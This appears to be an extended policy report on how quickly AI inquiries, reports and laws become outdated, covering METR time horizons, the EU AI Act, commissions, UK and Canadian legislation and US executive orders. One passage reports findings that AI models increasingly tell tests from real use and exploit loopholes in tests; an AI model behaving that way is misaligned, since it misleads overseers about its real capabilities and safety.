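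Progress has also been uneven. On METR's revised figures, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one of about 5 minutes. The horizon grew by less than half in those 14 months, when even the slower estimate would have implied a fourfold increase. Between February and November 2025 it rose more than fivefold, from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to what the 3.6-month estimate implies. The Commons inquiry into the governance of AI ended in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, so by this measure its findings went out of date much less while it ran than those of an equally long inquiry would have two years later.

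The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in a March 2026 note that its choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, because it had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. This has a limited effect on the calculation because the formula uses only the rate of growth. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which might make the doubling time wrong as well.

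A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for an AI model, except for a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon 100 times longer therefore does not mean that a model is 100 times better at any particular task.

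The largest doubts concern work outside the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. Tasks with checkable results also suit *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found a recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. METR's November tests included some that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving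 on tasks that are hard to score.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. For the same models, at a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap with OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Some of the gap may arise because real workloads include tasks that nobody could finish or that staff described badly. Even so, officials who want to know how soon AI will change ordinary office work should probably assume slower growth than the table shows, though they have less reason to do so for hacking, where success is easy to check.

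### Findings that age slowly

The calculation applies to findings about what models can do, but much of what an inquiry produces concerns who should be liable for a harm, what rights a person has when a machine makes a decision, or which body should enforce the rules. Mary Wells, for example, proposed that Canada should have an independent AI regulator, and the growth in time horizons since then has, if anything, strengthened her case.

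Findings of this kind can still go out of date when they depend on a technical definition. For that reason, Britain had to revise its embryo law to deal with cloning, but Parliament did not need to revisit its decision to have a licensing authority.

A time horizon is also a poor measure of danger. Doubling it does not double the risk of harm, because that risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well prepared its possible targets are. Some risks may rise suddenly once a model can supply what an attacker lacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An inquiry that reported a month before those tests would have missed this change, even if the time horizon had barely changed.

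Evidence that a model is safe can also go out of date because the tests become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A committee that accepted good test results in 2024 might have to re-examine the test methods as well as the results.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit checks, and require little of the rest. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which one company builds and thousands of others put to different uses. Because the rules depended on use, it was unclear who would be responsible for a model with no particular use.

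National governments began adding provisions on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, so specialists could already see the gap. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made closing it a political priority. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models to its version in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a compromise that December. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, almost 39 months after the proposal. At METR's slower estimate, time horizons would have grown nearly 50 times in that period. Had lawmakers not still been working on the text when ChatGPT arrived, they would have passed a law that ignored the most important products on the market. If they had finished in 18 months, they would have needed to amend it almost at once.

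The new chapter contained a number that has itself become outdated. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training compute was an attractive measure because a company can estimate it before the model is finished and an official can understand it without running tests.

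Training compute was also a reasonable stand-in for ability while companies improved models chiefly by training larger ones. Since then, Bengio and colleagues write, more of the gains have come from techniques applied after the initial training, including *inference-time scaling*, in which a model uses more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The threshold counts compute used to refine a model before release but not compute used to answer, so two models with the same training total can differ greatly in what they can do. Developers have also learned to get more from each operation, partly by training small models on the outputs of large ones, so a model below the threshold today may outperform one that was above it in 2024.

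The threshold still has some use. Larger training runs continue to produce better models, as Bengio and colleagues also found, so it covers many of the models that matter. The Act lets a company argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The Commission also has delegated power to change the threshold without a new statute. That depends on officials noticing the problem in time, which is a much smaller task than reopening the Act.

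In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the technical standards that companies were to follow to show that they complied with the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline kept by its research service, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

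On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

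| Part of the Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | Not in the original Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |

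The chapter that lawmakers added last therefore took effect before the one they had planned from the start. Most companies that use AI for hiring will not have to follow the high-risk rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The delay happened because there were too few engineers and lawyers to agree on what "accurate" or "robust" should mean in practice. It does not show that the rules had gone out of date, since a hiring system can discriminate in much the same way whatever its time horizon.

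Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. She is largely right about the high-risk duties, most of which will take effect later in much the same form. But the amendment also took machinery out of the Act's direct scope, allowed the Commission to limit overlaps with other product laws, and added the new ban. The ban became binding little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package, much faster than anything in the original Act.

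### Germany's two-year inquiry

In June 2018 Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, set up an *Enquete* commission on AI, a type of inquiry in which MPs and outside experts sit together as full members. It had 19 of each, who worked in groups on the economy, government, health, work, transport and media. The commission published a report of about 800 pages in the autumn of 2020.

The view of AI behind this division aged worst. The members mostly considered systems built for one job, such as reading a medical scan or steering a car. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from written instructions, a few months before the commission finished, and ChatGPT followed two years after the report. A reader in 2023 would have found plenty on AI in hospitals and on the roads, but little help with a single model that doctors, drivers and schoolchildren all used.

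The inquiry's slowness was not the main reason its findings went out of date. The European Commission made the same choice in April 2021. A one-month panel in the autumn of 2020 would very likely have made it too, because most experts did not yet expect one product to spread across every field so quickly. Most of the decisive evidence came after the inquiry had ended, when nobody was responsible for revisiting its findings.

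The commission's principles have lasted better. It wanted AI to serve people, with a human responsible for important decisions, and it generally favoured stricter rules where the risk was greater. Both ideas are in the AI Act. The first has become harder to carry out, because a doctor can check one scan far more easily than a manager can check the work of a program that completes a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. That was the longest time horizon METR found among public models in November 2026. The principle still holds, but the practical advice on how to follow it needs rewriting.

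### Updates between editions

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review supported by 30 governments and several international bodies, has tried to keep its findings current by publishing more often. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Like the old Office of Technology Assessment, it recommends no particular policy. It describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but the evidence also goes out of date.

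The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so the writers published two shorter "key updates" in between. The October 2025 update covered capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Although only the first of these refreshed the account of capabilities, it cut the longest wait for new findings on them from about 12 months to less than nine. Horizons therefore grew about fivefold between publications instead of tenfold.

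The updates add a fast process alongside the slow one. Outside specialists read early drafts of the full edition, and then government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. Those reviews largely explain why governments with little else in common can cite the same document. A short paper on one subject can skip some of the reviewing because readers can check it against the last full edition.

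Some findings still went out of date almost immediately. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its list, with a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. "Reliably" implies a much higher success rate than that, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but policymakers who remembered only the half hour would have badly underestimated what the newest models could sometimes do. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report, so the report did draw on the best available measure, but METR's figures had risen since it was written.

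Individual forecasters have done no better at staying current. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March the Opus 4.6 result had made her forecasts for software feel "much too conservative", she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison loose, but her January guess now looks more accurate than it did to her in March. A reviewer who updates after every striking result can overcorrect, which is one argument for updating every few months rather than every few weeks.

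Even frequent updates depend on measurements that take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and does not test every release. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and it did not publish results from a harder set of tasks until November. Reports on the strongest models that summer therefore lacked a reliable upper estimate, however often they were updated.

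## From recommendations to law

Even an up-to-date report changes no law until someone with power acts on it. Researchers usually measure how often that happens by counting the recommendations a government accepted, the laws that followed, or the changes in what politicians discussed, but each of these counts can mislead.

### Ways of measuring influence

Acceptance is the easiest outcome to count in a country like Britain, where ministers answer a committee's report in writing. But a panel can raise its acceptance rate by asking for little, or for something the government already planned to do. A government can also accept a recommendation and then do nothing, or fail to get it through the legislature, as happened with President Clinton's proposed ban on cloning a child.

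Counting only the recommendations that became law excludes promises that governments never kept, but the result depends on how long the researcher waits. Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock report, so a study that stopped after two years would have classed the committee as a failure. Showing that a report caused a law is harder still, because the researcher has to find out what officials intended before they read the report.

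A report can also change the agenda by making an idea respectable, or by preserving it until a politician takes it up years later. Most of the evidence for this comes from interviews, often with people who served on the panel and would like to believe it mattered. A report can be widely read without changing policy. After the riots of 1967, President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission, which blamed white racism for the condition of black city neighbourhoods. Its report sold more than two million copies but led to no significant change in policy, according to the political scientist Jordan Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*.

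### Tama's study of 51 commissions

Commissions have a poor reputation in Washington. Barack Obama once called setting one up "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". Jordan Tama tested that view in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* by studying all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and the end of 2006.

He included only advisory commissions that had at least one private citizen as a member and had to report within four years. This excludes the base-closure commissions, whose lists Congress could not amend, and investigations by congressional committees. Because he compared only advisory commissions that the two branches created, his comparison cannot show whether an executive consultation has more influence than a legislative inquiry.

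Tama's theory starts from the fact that commissions have no power, so their influence has to come from credibility. When respected people from both parties, none of them answerable to the president or Congress, sign the same report, politicians learn that its proposals are both sound and safe to support. This signal is most useful to politicians who are under pressure to act but can't agree on how. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2011) draws three hypotheses from this theory. A commission should have more effect if it follows a crisis (a disaster or a scandal), if the executive creates it, and if its mandate is narrow. He sets these against the rival views that the commissions with the most expertise have the most effect and that commissions hardly ever cause change.

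He measured a commission's impact by whether the government adopted its main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also asked commissioners, their staff and the officials responsible for each subject to rate the commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). He interviewed 209 people in all. The median commission scored 2.95. The lowest score, 1.33, went to a commission on women in the armed forces that reported in 1992.

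Tama then ran statistical tests that controlled for other characteristics of the commissions, and the results supported all three hypotheses. Political credibility mattered more than specialised knowledge. Presidential commissions generally had more influence than congressional ones, even though Congress had become their main creator, setting up 29 of the 45 national security panels formed between 1993 and 2011.

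Part of his explanation is speed. A president can create a commission with a signature, whereas Congress has to pass a law and then wait for the leaders of both parties to choose members. By then the public may have lost interest. The two best-known commissions of the 2000s differed widely in this respect. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that there probably were none. President Bush appointed a commission on the intelligence failure nine days later. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 needed an act of Congress, which Bush signed 442 days after the attacks. His initial opposition to the idea caused some of the delay.

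Bush created the commission in 2004 mostly to protect his re-election campaign. Its chairmen, the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, delivered 74 proposals in March 2005. *The New York Times* remarked that the commission could have saved a lot of paper by not publishing. A White House adviser met agency heads repeatedly to press them on the proposals they disliked. The director of the FBI opposed combining the bureau's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions in one service, but Bush overruled him. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered changes on that scale before the report. Their account is much better evidence of the report's influence than a count of adopted proposals, because it addresses what would have happened without it.

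The same story suggests another reason presidential panels do well. Bush could carry out much of the report by giving orders to people who worked for him. A commission created by Congress often proposes measures that only Congress can enact, and those measures need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Some of the difference Tama found may come from who had to act on the advice, rather than from how quickly the panel started work.

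### The 9/11 Commission and the role of crisis

The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created with a very broad mandate, received the highest score in the study, 4.61. It should have done badly under two of Tama's three hypotheses, but the crisis was so large that the delay in starting mattered little. Its five Republicans and five Democrats had all left public office, agreed on every recommendation, and continued lobbying with private money after the commission closed. Its July 2004 report proposed a national director to oversee all the intelligence agencies. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees resisted, but public support overcame their resistance, and the law was in force by the end of the year.

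Versions of the proposal went back at least to 1971. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply, discusses whether commissions invent their ideas or recycle them. Tama answers that they mostly recycle them, and that a unanimous bipartisan report gives an old idea support it could not get before.

Congress had already investigated the same attacks. The House and Senate intelligence committees ran a joint inquiry that found serious failures in the intelligence agencies, but its members disagreed over blame, some dissented harshly, and few people took up its proposals. Comparing this inquiry with the commission is close to a controlled comparison, because the event and the Congress were the same and the evidence was similar, but different people sat on the panel. Members of a congressional committee can win publicity by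 dissenting, while a retired governor on a commission gains nothing by it. Tama also thinks the time commissioners spend together in private helps them agree, and more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous.

A crisis can lead Congress to act on a report written before it. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that terrorists would probably attack Americans at home within 25 years, and proposed a homeland security agency. The press barely noticed. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and wrote a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, 22 months after the report and just inside Tama's two-year limit, so a researcher who checked after eight months would have found no effect.

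Recommendations can become law without a crisis, though. In a 2021 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Tama noted that Congress had just enacted 25 recommendations from a cybersecurity commission in a single defence bill. Congress had created the commission without a disaster to prompt it, and four of its members were serving legislators. Having legislators as members probably helped, since they could put the commission's proposals into a bill that Congress passes every year.

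### Objections to the study

Tama counted a commission as successful if the government adopted its proposals, whether or not they did any good. He defends this by arguing that a commission has usually disbanded by the time anybody carries out its advice. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers, accepts the defence but thinks the standard is rather low. He gives the example of a panel on the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, which counts as a success because it led to more money for embassy security, even though it did not change how seriously the country took terrorism. The 9/11 Commission similarly received the top score, although Congress gave the new intelligence director much less authority over budgets and staff than the commission wanted.

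The ratings are also shaky. Loch Johnson, another reviewer, compared two panels. The commission on terrorism that Paul Bremer led in 2000 scored 3.08, although none of its main recommendations was adopted within a year and a half. The Aspin-Brown commission on intelligence, which reported in 1996, scored 2.78, and Johnson credits it with several quiet administrative changes. He had worked for Aspin-Brown, so he is not neutral, but he also points out that between two and twenty people rated each commission, with a median of six, and with so few raters the gap between 2.78 and 3.08 means very little. Tama replied that the officials he asked would have known about changes that outsiders missed. That is true of the officials, but some of the raters were judging their own work.

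All 51 commissions dealt with national security, and Tama expects other subjects to be harder. Reorganising an intelligence agency does not affect most people's lives, but the spending cuts and tax rises proposed by Obama's commission on the national debt would have. Of its 18 members, 12 were sitting members of Congress and only 11 supported the final plan, which neither Obama nor Congress adopted. A law on AI that put duties on large companies and affected people's jobs would probably resemble the debt plan more than the reform of the FBI.

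The sharpest disagreement is with an earlier study by the political scientist Amy Zegart, summarised in *9/11* (2007). She spent two years tracing every unclassified recommendation for reforming American intelligence made between 1991 and 2001. Twelve commissions, government reviews and think-tank groups had made 340 recommendations, and she found no action on 268 of them (79%). Agencies fully carried out only 35, most of which were suggestions to study the problem more. Yet about 84% of the recommendations dealt with four weaknesses, including poor sharing of information, that investigators blamed after the attacks.

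Tama gives two reasons for the difference. Zegart required that agencies carry out a recommendation, while he required only that the government adopt it. Most of her panels also worked in a decade without a crisis to push politicians to act. The two studies also differ in that Tama looked at each commission's main proposals, while Zegart gave every proposal equal weight. A panel whose one major proposal became law while thirty minor ones were ignored would count as a success in his study and an almost complete failure in hers. Both agree that accurate advice about intelligence reform had very little effect before September 2001.

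### What British select committees achieve

Britain offers a better test of legislative inquiry, because its committees publish on nearly every subject. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, of the Constitution Unit at University College London, studied the work of seven select committees from 1997 to 2010. They tracked what happened to the committees' recommendations and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, describes it as a collaboration with the committees' staff. This gave the researchers good access, but the staff had a stake in the findings.

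Over those 13 years, they estimated, Commons select committees as a whole produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports with nearly 40,000 recommendations and conclusions. About 19,000 were aimed at central government. Ministers accepted about 40% of these and implemented a similar share.

Forty percent is far more than Zegart found, but the figure covers requests of very different sizes. About 40% of all recommendations asked for little or no change, and ministers accepted and carried out these more readily. Only about 20% concerned the government's flagship policies. Around a third of the recommendations for significant policy change succeeded. A proposal for a new statute would usually belong in that group, so a third is a better guide than 40% to a committee's chances of getting a law. Even a third may be too high, because a statute also needs drafting time and a place in a crowded parliamentary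 timetable.

Russell and Benton also listed seven kinds of influence that acceptance rates miss. Committees add to public debate, bring scattered evidence together, move neglected issues up a minister's list of priorities, get departments to talk to one another, hold officials to account and expose mistakes. The seventh is fear, since an official who expects to defend a policy before a hostile committee may fix it first. Counts of recommendations would miss that improvement because the committee never had to ask for it. But an ineffective committee would also like to believe that officials feared it, and although the interviews support the claim, they can't show how large the effect is.

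The researchers found committees most influential when they were strategic, timely or persistent, and thought committees should do more to follow up old inquiries. They also warned against "ambulance chasing", or pursuing whatever is in the news. This advice is in some tension with Tama's findings, since a committee that avoids the news may miss the moment when ministers are ready to act.

### The AI bill Britain did not get

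The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), because its members decided that AI was changing too fast to wait for the final one. By then its inquiry had received more than 100 written submissions and heard 24 witnesses. The committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, in which the British government lists the laws it plans for the coming session of Parliament.

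| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | The committee asks for an AI bill |
| 7 November 2023 | The King's Speech contains none |
| 16 November 2023 | The committee publishes the government's reply |
| 28 May 2024 | The committee publishes its final report, days before Parliament dissolves for an election |
| 17 July 2024 | The new Labour government promises AI legislation in its first King's Speech |
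| 10 January 2025 | The committee publishes the new government's reply, which agrees that a law is needed |
| 13 May 2026 | The King's Speech contains no AI bill |

The committee agreed its interim report on 19 July 2023 but did not publish it until the end of August, about ten weeks before the King's Speech it hoped to influence. By then the government had probably settled most of its programme. The government replied nine days after the speech, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

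The committee had warned that if the government missed this chance, the coming election would delay any law until late 2025. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, ministers offered in return to legislate if existing measures proved inadequate, they had found a targeted remedy, they doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises, and existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Each condition is reasonable, but together they allow a government to wait more or less indefinitely. In its final report, the committee therefore asked for quarterly statements to Parliament on whether the conditions had been met.

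The committee also looked at whether existing regulators could cope with AI. Ministers had set aside £10 million to prepare them. The committee calculated that if 14 regulators shared the money equally, each would get a sum equal to about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain.

Before winning the election, Labour promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the government told the committee it agreed a law was needed and would soon consult on one.

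This is hard to see as a success for the committee, although it would be one on a count of accepted recommendations. The government had made the same promise in its manifesto, so the committee had not persuaded it of anything, and the committee and the government had different laws in mind. Gilbert + Tobin explains that the committee's bill would mainly have written into statute the broad principles that existing regulators were already supposed to apply. Labour's bill was to cover only a few developers of frontier AI.

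No AI bill followed. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from the spring of 2026, lists two missed dates, the end of 2024 for a draft bill and the autumn of 2025 for a consultation that ministers had signalled. Its writer, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, is partisan, since he sponsors his own AI bill and wants a much wider law than Labour proposed, but the absence of a government bill is not in dispute. He adds that the government said it needed new laws on frontier AI, copyright and chatbots. The next King's Speech, in May, did not mention an AI bill, Jones (2026) reported in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. That was 32 months after the committee first asked for one, and MPs were asking again by the end of the year.

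The proposal lacked a minister prepared to spend time and call in favours for it. Tama told his reviewers that a commission's ideas need a champion inside government, though the champion may turn up only after the report. A second Trump administration hostile to regulating AI probably made championing the proposal less attractive, since a British law on the most powerful models would have applied mainly to American companies. The length of the inquiry was not the obstacle, since its first call for a law came within a year of its start and ministers of two parties had it in front of them. The proposal also had public support, judging by an Ada Lovelace Institute poll cited by Lord Holmes, in which 89% wanted an independent regulator.

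### California's year between veto and law

California enacted a law in the time the British government took to reply to its committee and miss its first deadlines. On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

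He announced at the same time that he would take advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and issued its final report on 17 June, 261 days after the veto. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that outsiders be able to check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. It did not endorse any particular bill.

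Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January as a smaller measure to protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the experts reported, he added disclosure requirements based on their work. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers of frontier AI must now publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

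No disaster or scandal had forced anyone to act, so on Tama's theory the group should have struggled. But its subject was narrow, and a bill was already moving, whose author wanted a law enough to try twice. Most unusually, the man who had to sign the bill had chosen the advisers, so he could hardly call their advice unsound. The executive panel supplied terms that became part of the legislature's statute 104 days later.

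It is less clear how much the experts changed. Wiener's vetoed bill had already included safety plans and whistleblower protections, so he supported both before the report. The group's main contribution was probably to show him which parts Newsom would accept, much as the 9/11 Commission made it possible to pass an old idea. The law Newsom accepted was weaker than the vetoed bill. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits, although the experts had recommended independent checking. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The panel therefore looks more successful if judged by the law's passage than by how many of its recommendations were adopted.

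### Canada's AI and Data Act

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as the third part of a larger privacy bill, without first holding a public consultation on the AI part. The Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. It gave enforcement to a commissioner inside the ministry responsible for promoting the industry. Academics and civil society groups objected to these provisions and to learning about them only once the bill was in Parliament.

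The government argued that a framework law that leaves details to regulations can keep up with a fast-moving technology, and officials planned to consult on those regulations for about two years after the Act passed. But this meant asking MPs to vote for a law without knowing which systems it would cover. That became harder to justify when ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill, because it was unclear whether the Act would apply to a general-purpose model at all.

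The consultation that should have preceded the bill took place in a Commons committee instead. When the committee took up the bill in September 2023, 15 months after its introduction, witnesses raised objections that a discussion paper would have brought out in 2021. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered substantial amendments that autumn, including new duties for general-purpose systems, so MPs had to examine a text that was still changing. They began voting on clauses in the spring of 2024, starting with the privacy sections, and never finished. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill.

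Skipping the consultation may not have killed the bill by itself. Trudeau led a minority government, and a dispute over documents had blocked most business in the Commons since late September 2024. The AI provisions were also tied to a privacy reform that had its own opponents. But the bill was 27 months old when the blockage began, and a few months of consultation before June 2022 might have saved much of the time that MPs spent repairing it. The government eventually consulted the public about AI on a large scale in the sprint of October 2025, but by then it had no bill for people to comment on.

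## How long executive measures last

Canada's government had no AI law to enforce after its AI bill died. The United States has no general federal AI law either, but since October 2023 two presidents have used executive orders and old statutes to gain some control over the most capable AI models. Both got results within months or days. Joe Biden's order lasted 448 days, and the export controls that Donald Trump's administration placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

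### What a president can do alone

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can tell them to write guidance, open an office or use a power Congress has given them, but it cannot on its own require a private company to do anything. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

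A president who wants to impose a duty on an AI company has to use a law that Congress passed for another purpose. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. The Trump administration used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses.

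A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Repealing a regulation normally takes much longer, because the agency has to follow the same procedures as it would to issue a new one. Export controls are an exception. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees the Commerce Department from most of those procedures and from the usual form of court review, so the department can impose or drop controls quickly. Anyone who sues has to argue that officials exceeded the act or violated the Constitution.

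| Measure | Legal basis | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Defense Production Act, through Biden's order | January 2024 | January 2025, when Trump revoked the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Existing powers of the federal standards agency | November 2023 | Still running under a new name |
| Export rule on model weights | Export Control Reform Act | January 2025 | May 2025, before companies had to comply |
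| Licence requirement for two Anthropic models | A letter under the same act | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A government request | 26 June 2026 | About 8 July 2026 |
| Early government access to new models | Trump's order of June 2026, which makes it voluntary | 31 July 2026 | No end date |

### Biden's order and what survived it

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave agencies more than 100 tasks to finish within a year, some within 30 days, but allowed 540 days to set up new AI research institutes. A year after the signing, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due by then on schedule. Congress's auditor, the GAO, had checked 13 tasks on managing AI and hiring people who understand it, and found all 13 done. But many of the tasks only required officials to write a report or convene a group, and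 the administration itself judged whether most of them were done.

The Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act to require companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

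The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to do the work. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release.

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, 83 days after its 365-day deadlines had passed. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump had called the requirement to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". Three days after the revocation, in the order that began the AI Action Plan, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with his policy.

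The reporting duty ended because it depended on a president who wanted to use the Defense Production Act to require it. The AI Safety Institute survived, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute did not need the executive order, because NIST already had the power to develop standards and the companies had agreed to the testing voluntarily. The new administration also wanted to use it to study national security risks.

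Some of Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI lasted too. The White House budget office replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept a chief AI officer in each agency and extra checks on high-impact uses. Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 telling the office to give agencies guidance on AI, so the office could rewrite its guidance but not stop issuing it.

A regulation did not necessarily last longer than an order. A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced models under export control for the first time. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Statutes change too, but the EU's amendments to its AI Act needed the approval of two institutions and took 250 days.

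### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration returned to testing frontier AI after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

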